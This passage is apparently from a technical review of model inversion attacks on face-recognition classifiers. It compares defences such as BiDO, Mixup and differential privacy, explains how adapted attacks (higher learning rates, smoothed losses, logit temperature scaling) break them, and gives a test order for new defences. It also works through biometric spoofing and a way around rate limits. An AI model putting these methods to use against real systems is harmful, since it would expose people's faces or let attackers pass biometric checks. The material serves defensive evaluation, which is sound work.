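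The first term on the right measures how much the person differs from the population, and it is the same for every model. If one classifier has more predictive power than another, the attacker's error against it must therefore be smaller by exactly the difference.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate but differ in predictive power. Suppose each classifier distinguishes two people, A and B, using only whether the face in a photograph has a beard. There are equal numbers of photographs of each person, and A has a beard in 90% of them and B in 10%. The first classifier gives A a confidence of 0.9 when there is a beard and 0.1 when there isn't. The second gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both assign the same labels, so both are 90% accurate. But an attacker using the first would correctly infer that A has a beard in 90% of photographs, while an attacker using the second would infer 60%. The predictive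 power of the two classifiers is 0.37 and 0.14 respectively, and the attacker's error is 0 and 0.23.

The paper's experiments measure predictive power differently, as the loss of test accuracy when the sensitive part of the face is hidden from the model. The researchers varied predictive power by changing the number of training images per class and by adding dropout or batch normalisation, two common training techniques. Attack accuracy generally rose with predictive power. This supports the claim but doesn't test the quantity in the theorem.

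The theorem also describes an ideal attacker who recovers the whole distribution. A real search follows gradients and can end at the wrong face even if the classifier contains enough information to find the right one. The divergence also includes every predictive pattern, visible or not. If a classifier relies on non-robust features, the ideal attacker learns which faint textures appear in the person's photographs, and nobody could recognise the person from those. Torp and colleagues trained classifiers to favour such features. One was 93.9% accurate, compared with 95.8% for an undefended model, but attack accuracy against it was only 5.8%.

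*DiffMI* makes the stronger claim that if a system that compares embeddings can reliably tell people apart, an image recovered from its output must resemble the person. Type I adversarial examples contradict this, because the system accepts them even though they don't show the person.

Torp and colleagues fitted a regression to 18 models to separate the effects of accuracy and robustness. Some models were undefended, and others had defences meant to reduce stored information. Test accuracy and accuracy under small adversarial perturbations together explained about 93% of the variation in attack accuracy. The estimated effect of test accuracy alone was close to zero, at −0.011 points of attack accuracy per point of test accuracy. But its 95% confidence interval extends more than one point in either direction, so the effect could still be substantial.

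The theorem concerns all possible photographs of a person, so it can't show that a model has memorised any of the ones it was trained on. This helps explain an apparent conflict with a 2018 analysis by Yeom and others, which found that vulnerability rises with overfitting, even though overfitting normally makes a model less predictive on new photographs. *The Secret Revealer* points out that the attacker in Yeom's analysis already knows the full distribution of the data and wants a detail from a particular training record. Both results can be true, since overfitting may expose individual records and predictive power exposes what a person generally looks like.

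### Three experiments on memorisation

Several defences try to make a classifier's internal features depend less on its training photographs, on the theory that this dependence causes the leak. Torp and colleagues tested the theory in three experiments on FaceScrub classifiers, using Plug and Play Attacks.

They first measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, the standard measure in this research:

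$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z) = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)\psi(Z)^\top] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(Z)]^\top \big\|^2$$

$X$ is a photograph, $Z$ is the network's internal features for it, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are non-linear transformations of $X$ and $Z$. The score is high if photographs that resemble each other also tend to have similar internal features. The table gives scores after each of the four main blocks of a ResNet-152. BiDO is a defence that explicitly penalises HSIC, and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on private photographs.

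| Classifier | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | HSIC after blocks 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% | 88.2% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 |
| BiDO, usual settings | 92.8% | 78.0% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 |
| BiDO, adjusted to lower HSIC | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy by 69 points without lowering HSIC, while the adjusted version of BiDO lowered HSIC in three blocks and still leaked heavily. HSIC is evidently a poor guide to attack accuracy. It also doesn't measure how much information the model contains, so these results don't show that the amount is irrelevant. Each block works only from the previous block's output, so block 4 can't contain more information about a photograph than block 2, yet in the adjusted model HSIC rises from 1.3 at block 2 to 71.8 at block 4.

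The success of TL-DMI is also in doubt, because Ho and colleagues found little benefit from the same type of defence when they used a multimodal model as the judge. If TL-DMI hides much less than attack accuracy suggests, its unchanged HSIC is less surprising.

Torp and colleagues next shuffled the names on the training photographs, so the classifier could fit them only by memorising which label went with which picture. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on new photographs. The attack failed, with an average FaceNet distance of 1.249 from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph with the same label, compared with 0.768 for a normally trained classifier. A ResNet-18 gave almost the same result.

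This is good evidence that a model can memorise its training labels without making the photographs recoverable by this attack. But memorising which of 530 names goes with a photograph takes only about nine bits, far less than storing the picture, so the claim by Torp and colleagues that these models memorise as much as possible is too strong. Shuffling also meant that each label covered photographs of many different people, so there was no prototype of a single person to find. Plug and Play Attacks can return only faces that the generator can produce, which may not include the memorised photographs.

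Wen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite result. They defined the memorisation of a photograph $x_i$ by comparing models trained with and without it:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[f_{D}(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[f_{D \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i]$$

Researchers trained six classifiers on between 1,000 and 20,000 CelebA images each, and average memorisation fell from 1.000 to 0.301 as the training set grew. They then showed the language model GPT-4o a training photograph with one reconstruction from each classifier, and asked which reconstruction looked most like the photograph. For the attack from *The Secret Revealer*, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the classifier trained on 1,000 images 33.5% of the time, and the one from the classifier trained on 20,000 images 5.3% of the time. Choosing at random would give 16.7% for each.

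The two findings are compatible given the number of photographs per person. The smallest training set apparently had one photograph of each of 1,000 people, so a prototype of the person was also a copy of the photograph. With 20 photographs per person, a good prototype need not look much like any one of them. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Memorisation alone doesn't predict the ranking. For Swin, a newer type of network, GPT-4o preferred the classifier trained on 2,000 images (36.9%) to the one trained on 1,000 (12.0%).

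In their last experiment, Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training photograph. They compared the resulting classifier with an undefended one whose training they had stopped early, so that the two had similar test accuracy.

| ResNet-152 classifier | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% of pixels removed | 91.0% | 59.2% | 0.819 |
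| Undefended, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 0.852 |
| Undefended, fully trained | 95.8% | 88.1% | 0.781 |

The classifier can't have memorised pixels it never saw, so the generator must have filled them in. This shows that an attack can recover a likeness without recovering the original pixel values. Some mathematical privacy guarantees miss this kind of leak because they cover only attackers who make unbiased estimates of the training data, not those who use outside knowledge of what faces look like.

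The 2.2% of pixels left after deleting the other 97.8% still hold more than 2.2% of the information about a face. They amount to about 1,100 colour pixels, as many as in a 33 × 33 pixel thumbnail. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the ones that remain reveal much about those that are missing. Torp and colleagues also trained an earlier model on the full photographs to find one set of pixel positions that was especially useful for telling the people apart, then kept those positions in every photograph.

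The attack accuracies come from an ordinary evaluation classifier, so neither 59.2% nor 63.4% is a reliable estimate of how many people a viewer would recognise. Comparing the two is more reliable, because FaceNet distance also shows no loss of likeness. The comparison is less clear for other combinations of model and attack. When Torp and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with IF-GMI, attack accuracy was 79.7% with most pixels removed and 89.7% for the undefended model stopped early.

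### Controls that trace a feature to its source

The most direct control is to retrain the classifier without the target and repeat the attack. Removing the target would leave the attack with no output to reconstruct from, so the tester can keep the target's output but train it on photographs of someone who looks similar. If viewers match 40% of the original reconstructions to the target, but also 6% of the reconstructions from the retrained classifier, about 34 percentage points of the original rate come from having the target in the training data. Training is partly random, so the tester should repeat this with several people and several training runs. They should also check whether the target appears in any data used to pretrain the classifier.

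Some developers try to remove a person from a finished model by adjusting its weights, which they call unlearning, but this is a poor substitute for retraining. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) starts from the idea that inversion should fail for a class that has truly been removed. An unrecognisable image is still weak evidence of removal, because basic inversion also fails on deep networks that have not undergone unlearning. The paper's attack can still identify the removed class from the probabilities the model assigns to such images.

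Retraining can't distinguish a likeness from an artefact, because the non-robust features of a person's class also come from that person's photographs. Only people, or a judge whose errors the tester has measured, can tell the two apart.

A tester can use held-out photographs to check whether the classifier has memorised particular pictures. The tester divides the target's photographs into two groups of equal size, keeping pictures from the same session together, and trains one classifier on each group. Suppose reconstructions from the classifier trained on group 1 have an average distance of 0.75 from group 1 and 0.85 from group 2, while those from the classifier trained on group 2 have average distances of 0.76 and 0.84. Both sets of reconstructions are closer to group 1, even though the second classifier was not trained on it, so the gap in the first result probably arises because group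 1 contains more typical pictures. Averaged across the two classifiers, reconstructions are only 0.01 closer to the photographs used to train their classifier than to the other group, which is little sign of memorisation.

A planted mark tests the same thing more visibly. Wen and colleagues added a black square, 16 pixels wide, to the corner of some CelebA training images. Of the attacks they show, DeepInversion (which uses statistics stored in the network) and the attack from *The Secret Revealer* clearly reproduced the square. Because the mark appeared in many images, this shows only that inversion can recover a repeated detail. To test whether it can copy a single photograph, a tester should put a different mark in one photograph of each person and keep all the marks out of the generator's training data.

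Changing the generator helps identify features that come from the population it was trained on. If a reconstruction shows a cleft chin with two generators trained on different faces, the classifier is the more likely source. If the chin changes, the result is ambiguous, because the second generator may be unable to draw a cleft chin, just as the one trained on artworks could not draw most faces. It is therefore best to run both generators against the original classifier and the one retrained without the target. A cleft chin that appears with both generators, but only when the target was in the training data, almost certainly came from the target's photographs.

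## Testing whether a defence holds

Developers who find that a classifier leaks can retrain it with a defence and run the attack again. If the second attack recovers fewer people, the new model may hold less information about them, or the attack may just have become worse at extracting it. Developers can't tell which by running a published attack with its usual settings, because researchers mostly chose those settings for undefended models. To test the defence, developers need an adaptive attack, which is one adjusted to that defence.

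### Changing what the model returns

Some defences change a classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. The simplest is rounding, which slowed Adler's search using match scores but didn't stop it.

Certified smoothing is more elaborate. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, add random noise to many copies of each submitted image, classify them all and return the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies would get that label, the label provably stays the same for every image within a distance

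$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The idea is to hide the label changes that a label-only attack steers by. Jin and colleagues tested it with the boundary repulsion attack, at its recommended settings, on a classifier covering 1,000 people from CelebA. They compared it with noisy training (described below) and with an interface that sometimes returns a random wrong name.

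| Protection | Accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.03$ | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.06$ | 95.0% | 17% |
| Noisy training, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| Noisy training, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Random wrong names | 95.4% | 71% |

With $\sigma = 0.1$, attack accuracy fell to 4%. Each smoothed answer required running the classifier 100 times. The classifier's 100% accuracy is suspiciously high for CelebA, where undefended classifiers usually score 85% to 92% on new photographs, so the test images may have come from the training set.

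The certificate probably doesn't explain the fall. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.12. Spread evenly over the 12,288 numbers in a 64-by-64 colour image, this allows each number to change by about 0.001, or a quarter of a brightness step. The attack probes by moving a generator's latent code, and even its smallest probes almost certainly change the face by more than that. The experiment also skipped the certification step so that the model always gave an answer. The results are therefore experimental evidence about one attack at one group of settings. An attacker might do better with larger probes, and one who holds the weights can leave out the noise.

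### Adding noise during training

Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. It clips the gradient from each training photograph to a maximum length and adds random noise before every update. The guarantee compares two training sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

$M(D)$ is the model trained on $D$, $S$ is any set of possible models, and $\delta$ is a very small number. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less anyone can learn about whether a record was in the training set.

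If differential privacy counts each photograph as one record, it gives only a weak guarantee to a person who appears in many. The CelebA classifiers train on about 30 photographs per person. With $\varepsilon = 1$, removing one photograph changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.7 (ignoring $\delta$), but removing all 30 can change it by a factor of up to $e^{30}$, about ten trillion. *The Secret Revealer* also argues that differential privacy limits membership inference but isn't designed to protect the features that inversion recovers. In its experiments, the standard form of differential privacy gave little protection against inversion.

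If a developer treats all of a person's photographs as one record, a model trained with that person would have to behave almost identically to one trained without them. A classifier can hardly meet that requirement and still recognise the person.

In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, training with the smallest amount of noise tested lowered attack accuracy from 73% to 44%. However, $\varepsilon$ was about 115 million at that noise level and more than 3 million at the highest, so the formal guarantee was meaningless. They also replaced the network's batch normalisation layers to make noisy training possible, which may account for part of the fall in attack accuracy.

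### Changing what the model learns

Most defences for face classifiers alter the training in some other way. Two of them penalise dependence between the photographs and the network's internal features. MID inserts a narrow layer before the last one and penalises an estimate of the information about the photograph that passes through it. BiDO uses HSIC, the dependence measure from the memorisation experiments, and minimises

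$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_x \sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j, Y)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary training loss, $X$ the photographs, $Z_j$ the features after block $j$ and $Y$ the names. The last term keeps the features useful for telling people apart. Those experiments showed that BiDO doesn't lower this dependence at its usual settings, and they cast doubt on its benefit too. The BiDO model leaked more than an undefended one that Torp and colleagues had stopped training early (78.0% against 63.4%), with only about one point more test accuracy.

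TL-DMI uses transfer learning to try to reduce how much private information a network stores. It starts with a network already trained on public photographs of everyday objects and freezes the early layers, so that training on private data adjusts fewer weights.

Other defences are meant to disrupt the attacker's search. Negative label smoothing makes the model overconfident by training it towards a target slightly above 100% for the right person and slightly below zero for everyone else. Trap-MID plants a hidden trigger pattern for each name. The model assigns that name to any image containing the pattern, so a search may find the trigger instead of the face.

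Data augmentation changes the training photographs. MIDRE erases a random part of each one, so the network never sees a whole face in a single image. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7, the model should give 70% of its confidence to the first person and 30% to the second. Developers already use Mixup to make models more accurate on new data, so it would be a convenient defence if it worked.

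### The same models under an adapted search

In October 2026 Smith and colleagues tested these defences with the adapted Plug and Play Attacks (PPA) described earlier. These attacks multiply the learning rate by ten, and the larger steps may escape local peaks that a defence creates. They use either ordinary cross-entropy or cross-entropy with the defence's negative label smoothing.

The smoothed version keeps pushing when ordinary cross-entropy has almost stopped. The gradient of the loss with respect to the target's logit is

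$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - q_c$$

where $p_c$ is the confidence and $q_c$ the value the loss aims for. Ordinary cross-entropy sets $q_c$ to 1, so at a confidence of 99.9% the gradient is only −0.001. With the smoothing that Smith and colleagues used and 530 people, $q_c$ is about 1.05. The gradient at the same confidence is −0.051, about 50 times as large, and it never reaches zero.

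The table gives attack accuracies for ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub. The third column of figures shows the highest accuracy across the standard attack and the two adapted ones. The last column shows the highest accuracy when the adversarially trained evaluator scores the images.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Standard attack | Strongest attack | Strongest attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
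| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% | 36.4% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| MIDRE | 94.1% | 45.6% | 70.4% | 55.2% |
| Mixup | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 71.9% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| Anti-adversarial training | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

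Under the adapted attack, leakage rose from 10.5% to 69.2% with negative label smoothing and from 40.1% to 87.3% with Trap-MID. The Trap-MID figure is higher than the undefended model's under the standard attack. The undefended model also leaked more under the adapted attack, so the fair comparison is between the strongest attacks on each model. Measured that way, negative label smoothing reduced leakage by 28 points rather than 72, and Trap-MID by 10 rather than 42. TL-DMI did best among the practical defences, although the earlier rescoring with a multimodal judge showed little benefit from that type of defence.

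Taking the highest of three results could overstate the attacker's success, because a real attacker has no evaluator for checking which attack worked best. This makes little difference here, because an attacker who always used the smoothed loss with the higher learning rate would have beaten the standard attack on every model in the table except the last.

Adapting an attack doesn't always make it much more accurate. On CelebA, the adapted attacks' accuracy against negative label smoothing rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while their accuracy against the undefended model rose from 45.9% to 69.5%. The same changes improved IF-GMI, which adjusts a generator's intermediate features, against only three of the defences. One of these was negative label smoothing, where its accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. Against the undefended model, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 90.8%. A tenfold learning rate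 evidently doesn't improve every attack, so a tester has to tune the rate for each one.

Some inventors of these defences had run their own adaptive tests. For negative label smoothing, they tried other losses and other learning rates, but not cross-entropy with a higher learning rate, the combination that recovered most of the leak. The Trap-MID tests covered attackers who knew about the triggers, and the MIDRE tests covered those who knew about the erasing. Both targeted a weakness specific to the defence, whereas Smith and colleagues found more by changing ordinary settings.

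### Confident about strangers

In November 2026 Zhang and colleagues proposed a reason why the standard search fails against BiDO, MIDRE and negative label smoothing. All three defences make the classifier very confident about people it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues call this false certainty. A generator-based search starts from strangers' faces, so it can reach near-maximal confidence and stall while the image still shows someone other than the target, as their map of the latent space showed.

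Eight versions of each defence were trained at different strengths but with similar test accuracy. In the table, a correlation near −1 means that attacks were less accurate against versions that classified strangers with more confidence.

| Model | Average top confidence for strangers | Correlation with attack accuracy | Strangers accepted when the threshold admits 95% of known people |
|---|---|---|---|
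| Undefended | 0.42 | – | 19.4% |
| BiDO | 0.60 | −0.96 | 23.0% |
| MIDRE | 0.88 | −0.94 | 27.8% |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.90 | −0.91 | 97.6% |

The correlations are strong, but strengthening a defence could raise false certainty and lower attack accuracy without one causing the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed the confidence directly, by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. For example, dividing logits of 5, 2 and 1 by 4 reduces the confidence for the first person from 93.6% to 54%. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted labels and the test accuracy don't change.

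Raising the temperature of the defended models from 4 to 35 cut average confidence in strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% (24% in the paper's introduction) to 84%. Lowering the temperature of an undefended model had the opposite effect, raising confidence in strangers from 0.38 to 0.94 and cutting attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

The temperature test is good evidence that confidence affects the attack, but it may not show that the gradient search stops early. The Poincaré loss divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values, so dividing them all by 35 first doesn't change the loss. If the test used that loss, as the protocol for the paper's attacks specifies, temperature could only have affected the attack's choice of starting faces and finished images, which it ranks by confidence. That ranking is almost useless when a model gives a great many faces a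 confidence close to 1.

Although the paper presents the temperature test as an explanation, it also works as an adaptive attack, because anyone with the weights can divide the logits by 35.

False certainty about strangers' faces can't fully explain why these defences resist attack. BiDO+, a later version of BiDO that also trains on strangers' faces, cut the classifier's average confidence on such faces from 0.60 to 0.22, yet attack accuracy rose only from 49.4% to 52.4%. TL-DMI also resisted the standard attack, though its average confidence on strangers' faces was only 0.48.

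Negative label smoothing can weaken systems that must reject unknown people, such as a watchlist camera that most passers-by should not trigger. With a threshold that admits 95% of known people, an undefended model would accept 194 of 1,000 strangers, and the model with negative label smoothing would accept 976. The figure of 976 depends heavily on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also report the area under the curve that plots known people accepted against strangers accepted. It is 93.7% for negative label smoothing, about the same as for the undefended model. Together, this area and the figure of 976 imply that a stricter threshold, which accepts 20% of strangers, would still admit at least 87% of known people, compared with about 95% for the undefended model. An operator who recalibrated the threshold would therefore avoid most of the damage, but one who kept the old threshold might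 not notice the problem until strangers started to match.

### The conflict over Mixup

Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup as a defence without false certainty. In their tests it cut PPA's attack accuracy on a FaceScrub classifier from 85.93% to 10.93%, and it had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of eight settings. A month earlier, Smith and colleagues had reported 48.8% for Mixup under the standard attack and 90.6% under an adapted one. Both groups used ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, but the set-ups differ in ways that matter:

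| | Zhang and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing parameter $\alpha$ | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Test accuracy, undefended | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| Test accuracy, Mixup | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| PPA, undefended | 85.9% | 82.3% |
| PPA, Mixup | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Second attack at its usual settings, Mixup | 12.3% (PPDG) | 76.1% (IF-GMI) |
| Adapted PPA, Mixup | none reported | 90.6% |

The parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly Mixup blends the photographs, because $\lambda$ comes from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. One of the two photographs makes up more than 90% of the blend about 48% of the time when $\alpha = 0.4$, but only 3% of the time when $\alpha = 2.5$. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested trained almost entirely on heavily blended faces, while nearly half the images in the other experiment looked much like ordinary photographs. This difference probably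 explains a good part of the gap between 10.9% and 48.8%. It also fits the test accuracies, which rose with mild blending and fell with heavy blending.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the protection to blending the images rather than the labels. Ordinary label smoothing, which softens the labels but leaves the photographs unchanged, protected no better than having no defence, with an attack accuracy of 86.3%.

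But they ran both attacks only with the original protocols and the Poincaré loss, and report no adaptive attack on Mixup. Their own measurements give reason to run one. Under Mixup the search had smaller gradients and ended further from the target than on an undefended model, as you would expect if the information were still there but hard for that particular search to reach. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, the adapted attack reduced the average FaceNet distance for Mixup from 0.932 to 0.725, close to the 0.712 for the undefended model, so the rise to 90.6% isn't caused just by the choice of evaluator.

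Heavy blending may well hide more than mild blending does, but settling this would require running the adapted attack at $\alpha = 2.5$, which neither paper does. Until someone does, the 10.93% shows only how PPA performs at its default settings and isn't a sound estimate of the leak. Mild Mixup, the version that improves accuracy, offers almost no protection against the adapted attack.

### Leakage and adversarial robustness

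A way to predict leakage without running an inversion would help expose results like these. Torp and colleagues proposed adversarial robustness, one of the two predictors in their regression on 18 models. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after the most damaging of four attacks has changed each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$ (here a size of change, not a privacy budget). They then fitted

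$$\mathrm{logit}(\mu) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected attack accuracy, $A$ is ordinary test accuracy, and the other terms are robust accuracies at three values of $\varepsilon$. All three changes are smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps in an image file.

The 18 models were either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952 (1 would be perfect). Each one-point drop in attack accuracy was associated with a loss of 0.31 points of robust accuracy at the largest $\varepsilon$, 5.4 at the middle one and 0.91 at the smallest. The middle figure is nearly useless because its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 58.3. The relationship didn't hold for defences that disrupt the search's gradients, and Torp and colleagues hadn't expected it to.

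Smith and colleagues suspected that those exceptions came from weak attacks. The original formula did poorly on 32 models from outside the first study's defence families, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.317. They refitted it on 16 models from the original families and again predicted the other 32:

| How they measured leakage | Pseudo-$R^2$ on the 32 models | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, ordinary evaluator | 0.598 | 28 points |
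| Strongest attack, ordinary evaluator | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Standard attack, robust evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Strongest attack, robust evaluator | 0.740 | 16 points |

The second row supports the theory more cleanly because it changes only the attack. The robust evaluator may improve the fit partly because it favours adversarially trained models, which make up eight of the 32. If so, some of the correlation comes from the measurement itself. The formula is also typically off by 16 percentage points, so when it predicts 50%, the true figure could easily be 34% or 66%. It can flag a defence whose leakage looks too low for its robustness, but it can't replace running the attack.

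### Anti-adversarial training and its price

A correlation between robustness and leakage doesn't show that one causes the other. The randomised trial by Torp and colleagues, in which an extra objective cut attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5%, is better evidence. They call the method anti-adversarial training, or AT-AT, because it teaches a model to obey small perturbations instead of ignoring them:

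$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y') \,\big]$$

The first term rewards the model for giving the right name $y$ to the original photograph, and the second rewards it for giving a random wrong name $y'$ after an invisible change $\delta$. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, the extra term must have caused the fall, though it may have effects other than making the model less robust.

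AT-AT is also the only method that the adapted attacks failed to weaken on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, where attack accuracy stayed at 5.8%. On CelebA with a DenseNet-169, attack accuracy rose slightly, from 8.6% to 10.9%. AT-AT's protection may depend on the implementation. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own versions, the standard attack reached 20.7% accuracy on FaceScrub with ResNet-152 and 56.4% on CelebA with a DenseNet-121, compared with 65.1% against the undefended DenseNet-121.

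AT-AT lowered ordinary accuracy by only about two points in the original FaceScrub experiment, but it weakens security much more. One of the four attacks used to measure robust accuracy needs only the model's scores. When this attack could change each pixel by up to 0.0025, less than one brightness step, the undefended model still classified 89.4% of images correctly and the AT-AT model 10.1%. Someone could therefore alter a photograph invisibly and have a biometric system identify it as another person. Undefended models aren't safe either, since the accuracy of both kinds falls to zero when an attacker has the weights and can change pixels by eight steps. But AT-AT makes the attack possible with much smaller changes and less access. Torp and colleagues present AT-AT as a defence, while Smith and colleagues, who include all three of the same researchers, call it an experimental tool and not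 a practical defence.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, Mixup lost 0.12 points of robust accuracy for each point by which it lowered attack accuracy, compared with 1.30 for AT-AT. Mixup's advantage depends on how strong the attack is. In the results of Smith and colleagues, mild Mixup lost 6.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered the strongest attack's accuracy by 6.3 points, a ratio of about 1.0, compared with 0.94 for AT-AT.

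### An order of tests for a new defence

Cheap tests that could already sink the defence should come first.

1. Train an undefended model on the same data, and stop a second one early so that its test accuracy matches the defended model's. If the early-stopped model leaks no more, the defence adds nothing.
2. Run a standard attack on all three models with published settings. The result for the undefended model should be close to the published figure; otherwise the attack itself needs fixing first.
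3. Vary the loss and the learning rate together, for instance three losses at four learning rates. Testing them one at a time missed the weakness in negative label smoothing. Choose the settings on one group of people and report the results on another, and give the undefended model the same tuning.
4. Compare the defended model's score for each finished reconstruction with its score for a held-out photograph of the same person. If the photograph scores higher, the search stopped short, and larger steps, more steps or new starting points may help. If a poor likeness scores higher than the photograph, the search is doing its job but the score is leading it to the wrong image. A different generator or averaged gradients are then more promising.
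5. Divide the logits by several temperatures before the attack ranks its starting faces and finished images. This takes one line of code and defeats a defence that relies mainly on overconfidence.
6. Repeat the test with an attack of a different design. IF-GMI exposed much of the Mixup leak without any adaptation.
7. Write an attack for the particular defence, assuming that the attacker knows how it works. For Trap-MID, that could mean penalising images that contain a trigger. For AT-AT, the attacker could train a robust copy of the model on its answers to public faces and invert the copy. For smoothed labels, larger probes are the obvious choice.
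8. Have several evaluators and a sample of human viewers score the strongest attack's images, including those from the undefended model.
9. Measure the price on the same trained models: test accuracy, the share of strangers accepted at the threshold the operator will use, and robust accuracy at several sizes of change. If the model leaks far less than its robustness predicts, go back to step 3 and search harder before believing the result.

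## Judging the privacy risk of a system in use

A recovery rate measures how often an attack worked in a test. The risk to a real system depends on who could run the attack on it and what they would gain. A 30% recovery rate is alarming for a model that anyone can download, but it matters much less for a model on a server with restricted access if everyone the model identifies already has a portrait on a public staff page.

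### Questions to ask about the system

The tester should first list who can access the model and what it returns to each of them, because this determines which published attacks apply. The list should include people the owner never meant to have access, such as a thief who copies a backup or an engineer who leaves with the model file.

The risk also depends on whether people are in the training set or only enrolled. Enrolled users are exposed mainly through their templates, which require a different test.

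An attacker gains less if the person's face is already public. Most published tests use celebrities, and even a perfect reconstruction of a celebrity's face reveals almost nothing new. An employee who keeps their face off the internet to avoid a violent former partner has much more to lose. An average over all staff could hide the risk to that employee, so the tester should ask who has reason to keep their face private and test those people individually, with their agreement.

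Finally, the tester should decide which harm the test is about, because each one needs a different measure:

| Harm | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of appearance | Someone with a name learns what the person looks like | How often viewers pick the person out of a line-up, compared with controls |
| Linking a face to a name | Someone photographs a stranger and learns who they are | How accurately the system names people in outside photographs |
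| Passing a biometric check | Someone logs in as another person | How often the system accepts the result at its operating threshold |

A pattern that the model accepts may let an attacker log in, even if it is unrecognisable and so doesn't show what the person looks like. If the classifier returns names, an attacker can identify someone in a photograph by submitting it, without using inversion, so a defence against inversion doesn't reduce this harm.

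### A staff classifier and a verification service

In one hypothetical system, a company trains a classifier on its 400 employees and ships it, weights included, inside an app for reception desks. In another, a bank runs a verification service on its own server, limits the number of attempts, and returns only "accept" or "reject".

| | Staff classifier in an app | Verification service |
|---|---|---|
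| Who can reach the weights | Anyone who gets a copy of the app | The bank, its vendor and anyone who breaks in |
| What an outsider can obtain | Exact scores and gradients | A few yes/no answers a day |
| Whose faces influenced the weights | The employees | The vendor's training subjects |
| Main exposure of users | The weights | The stored templates |
| Whether the owner can interrupt an attack | No | Yes |

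An attacker who extracts the classifier from the app can query it offline, where the company can't see the queries or withdraw the copy. Retraining the model without a former employee's data protects that employee only from people who don't have the old version.

Suppose viewers recognise 14 of 100 employees from the reconstructions, but only 4 of 100 when the tester retrains the classifier without that employee. The ten-point difference suggests that the weights expose the appearance of about 40 of the 400 employees. Moving the classifier to a server would probably help the company more than adding a training defence, because the attacker would lose access to the gradients and the company could limit queries. The company could also switch to a feature extractor trained on other people, but it would then have to protect the employees' templates.

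The bank's rate limit makes a long search impractical. At ten attempts a day, the attack that recovers a template from about 10,000 accept/reject answers would take nearly three years, and the version that needs about 2,000 would take 200 days. Both also require the attacker to inject templates directly into the matching module.

Limiting attempts per account doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any account. Suppose the service accepts one stranger in a thousand and allows ten attempts per account. If the attempts are independent, the attacker has about a 1% chance of getting into each account, and would get into about 100 of 10,000 accounts without reconstructing anyone's face. The bank therefore also needs to limit attempts by device or network address, and the tester should report this weakness even though it isn't model inversion.

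### Incidents outside research

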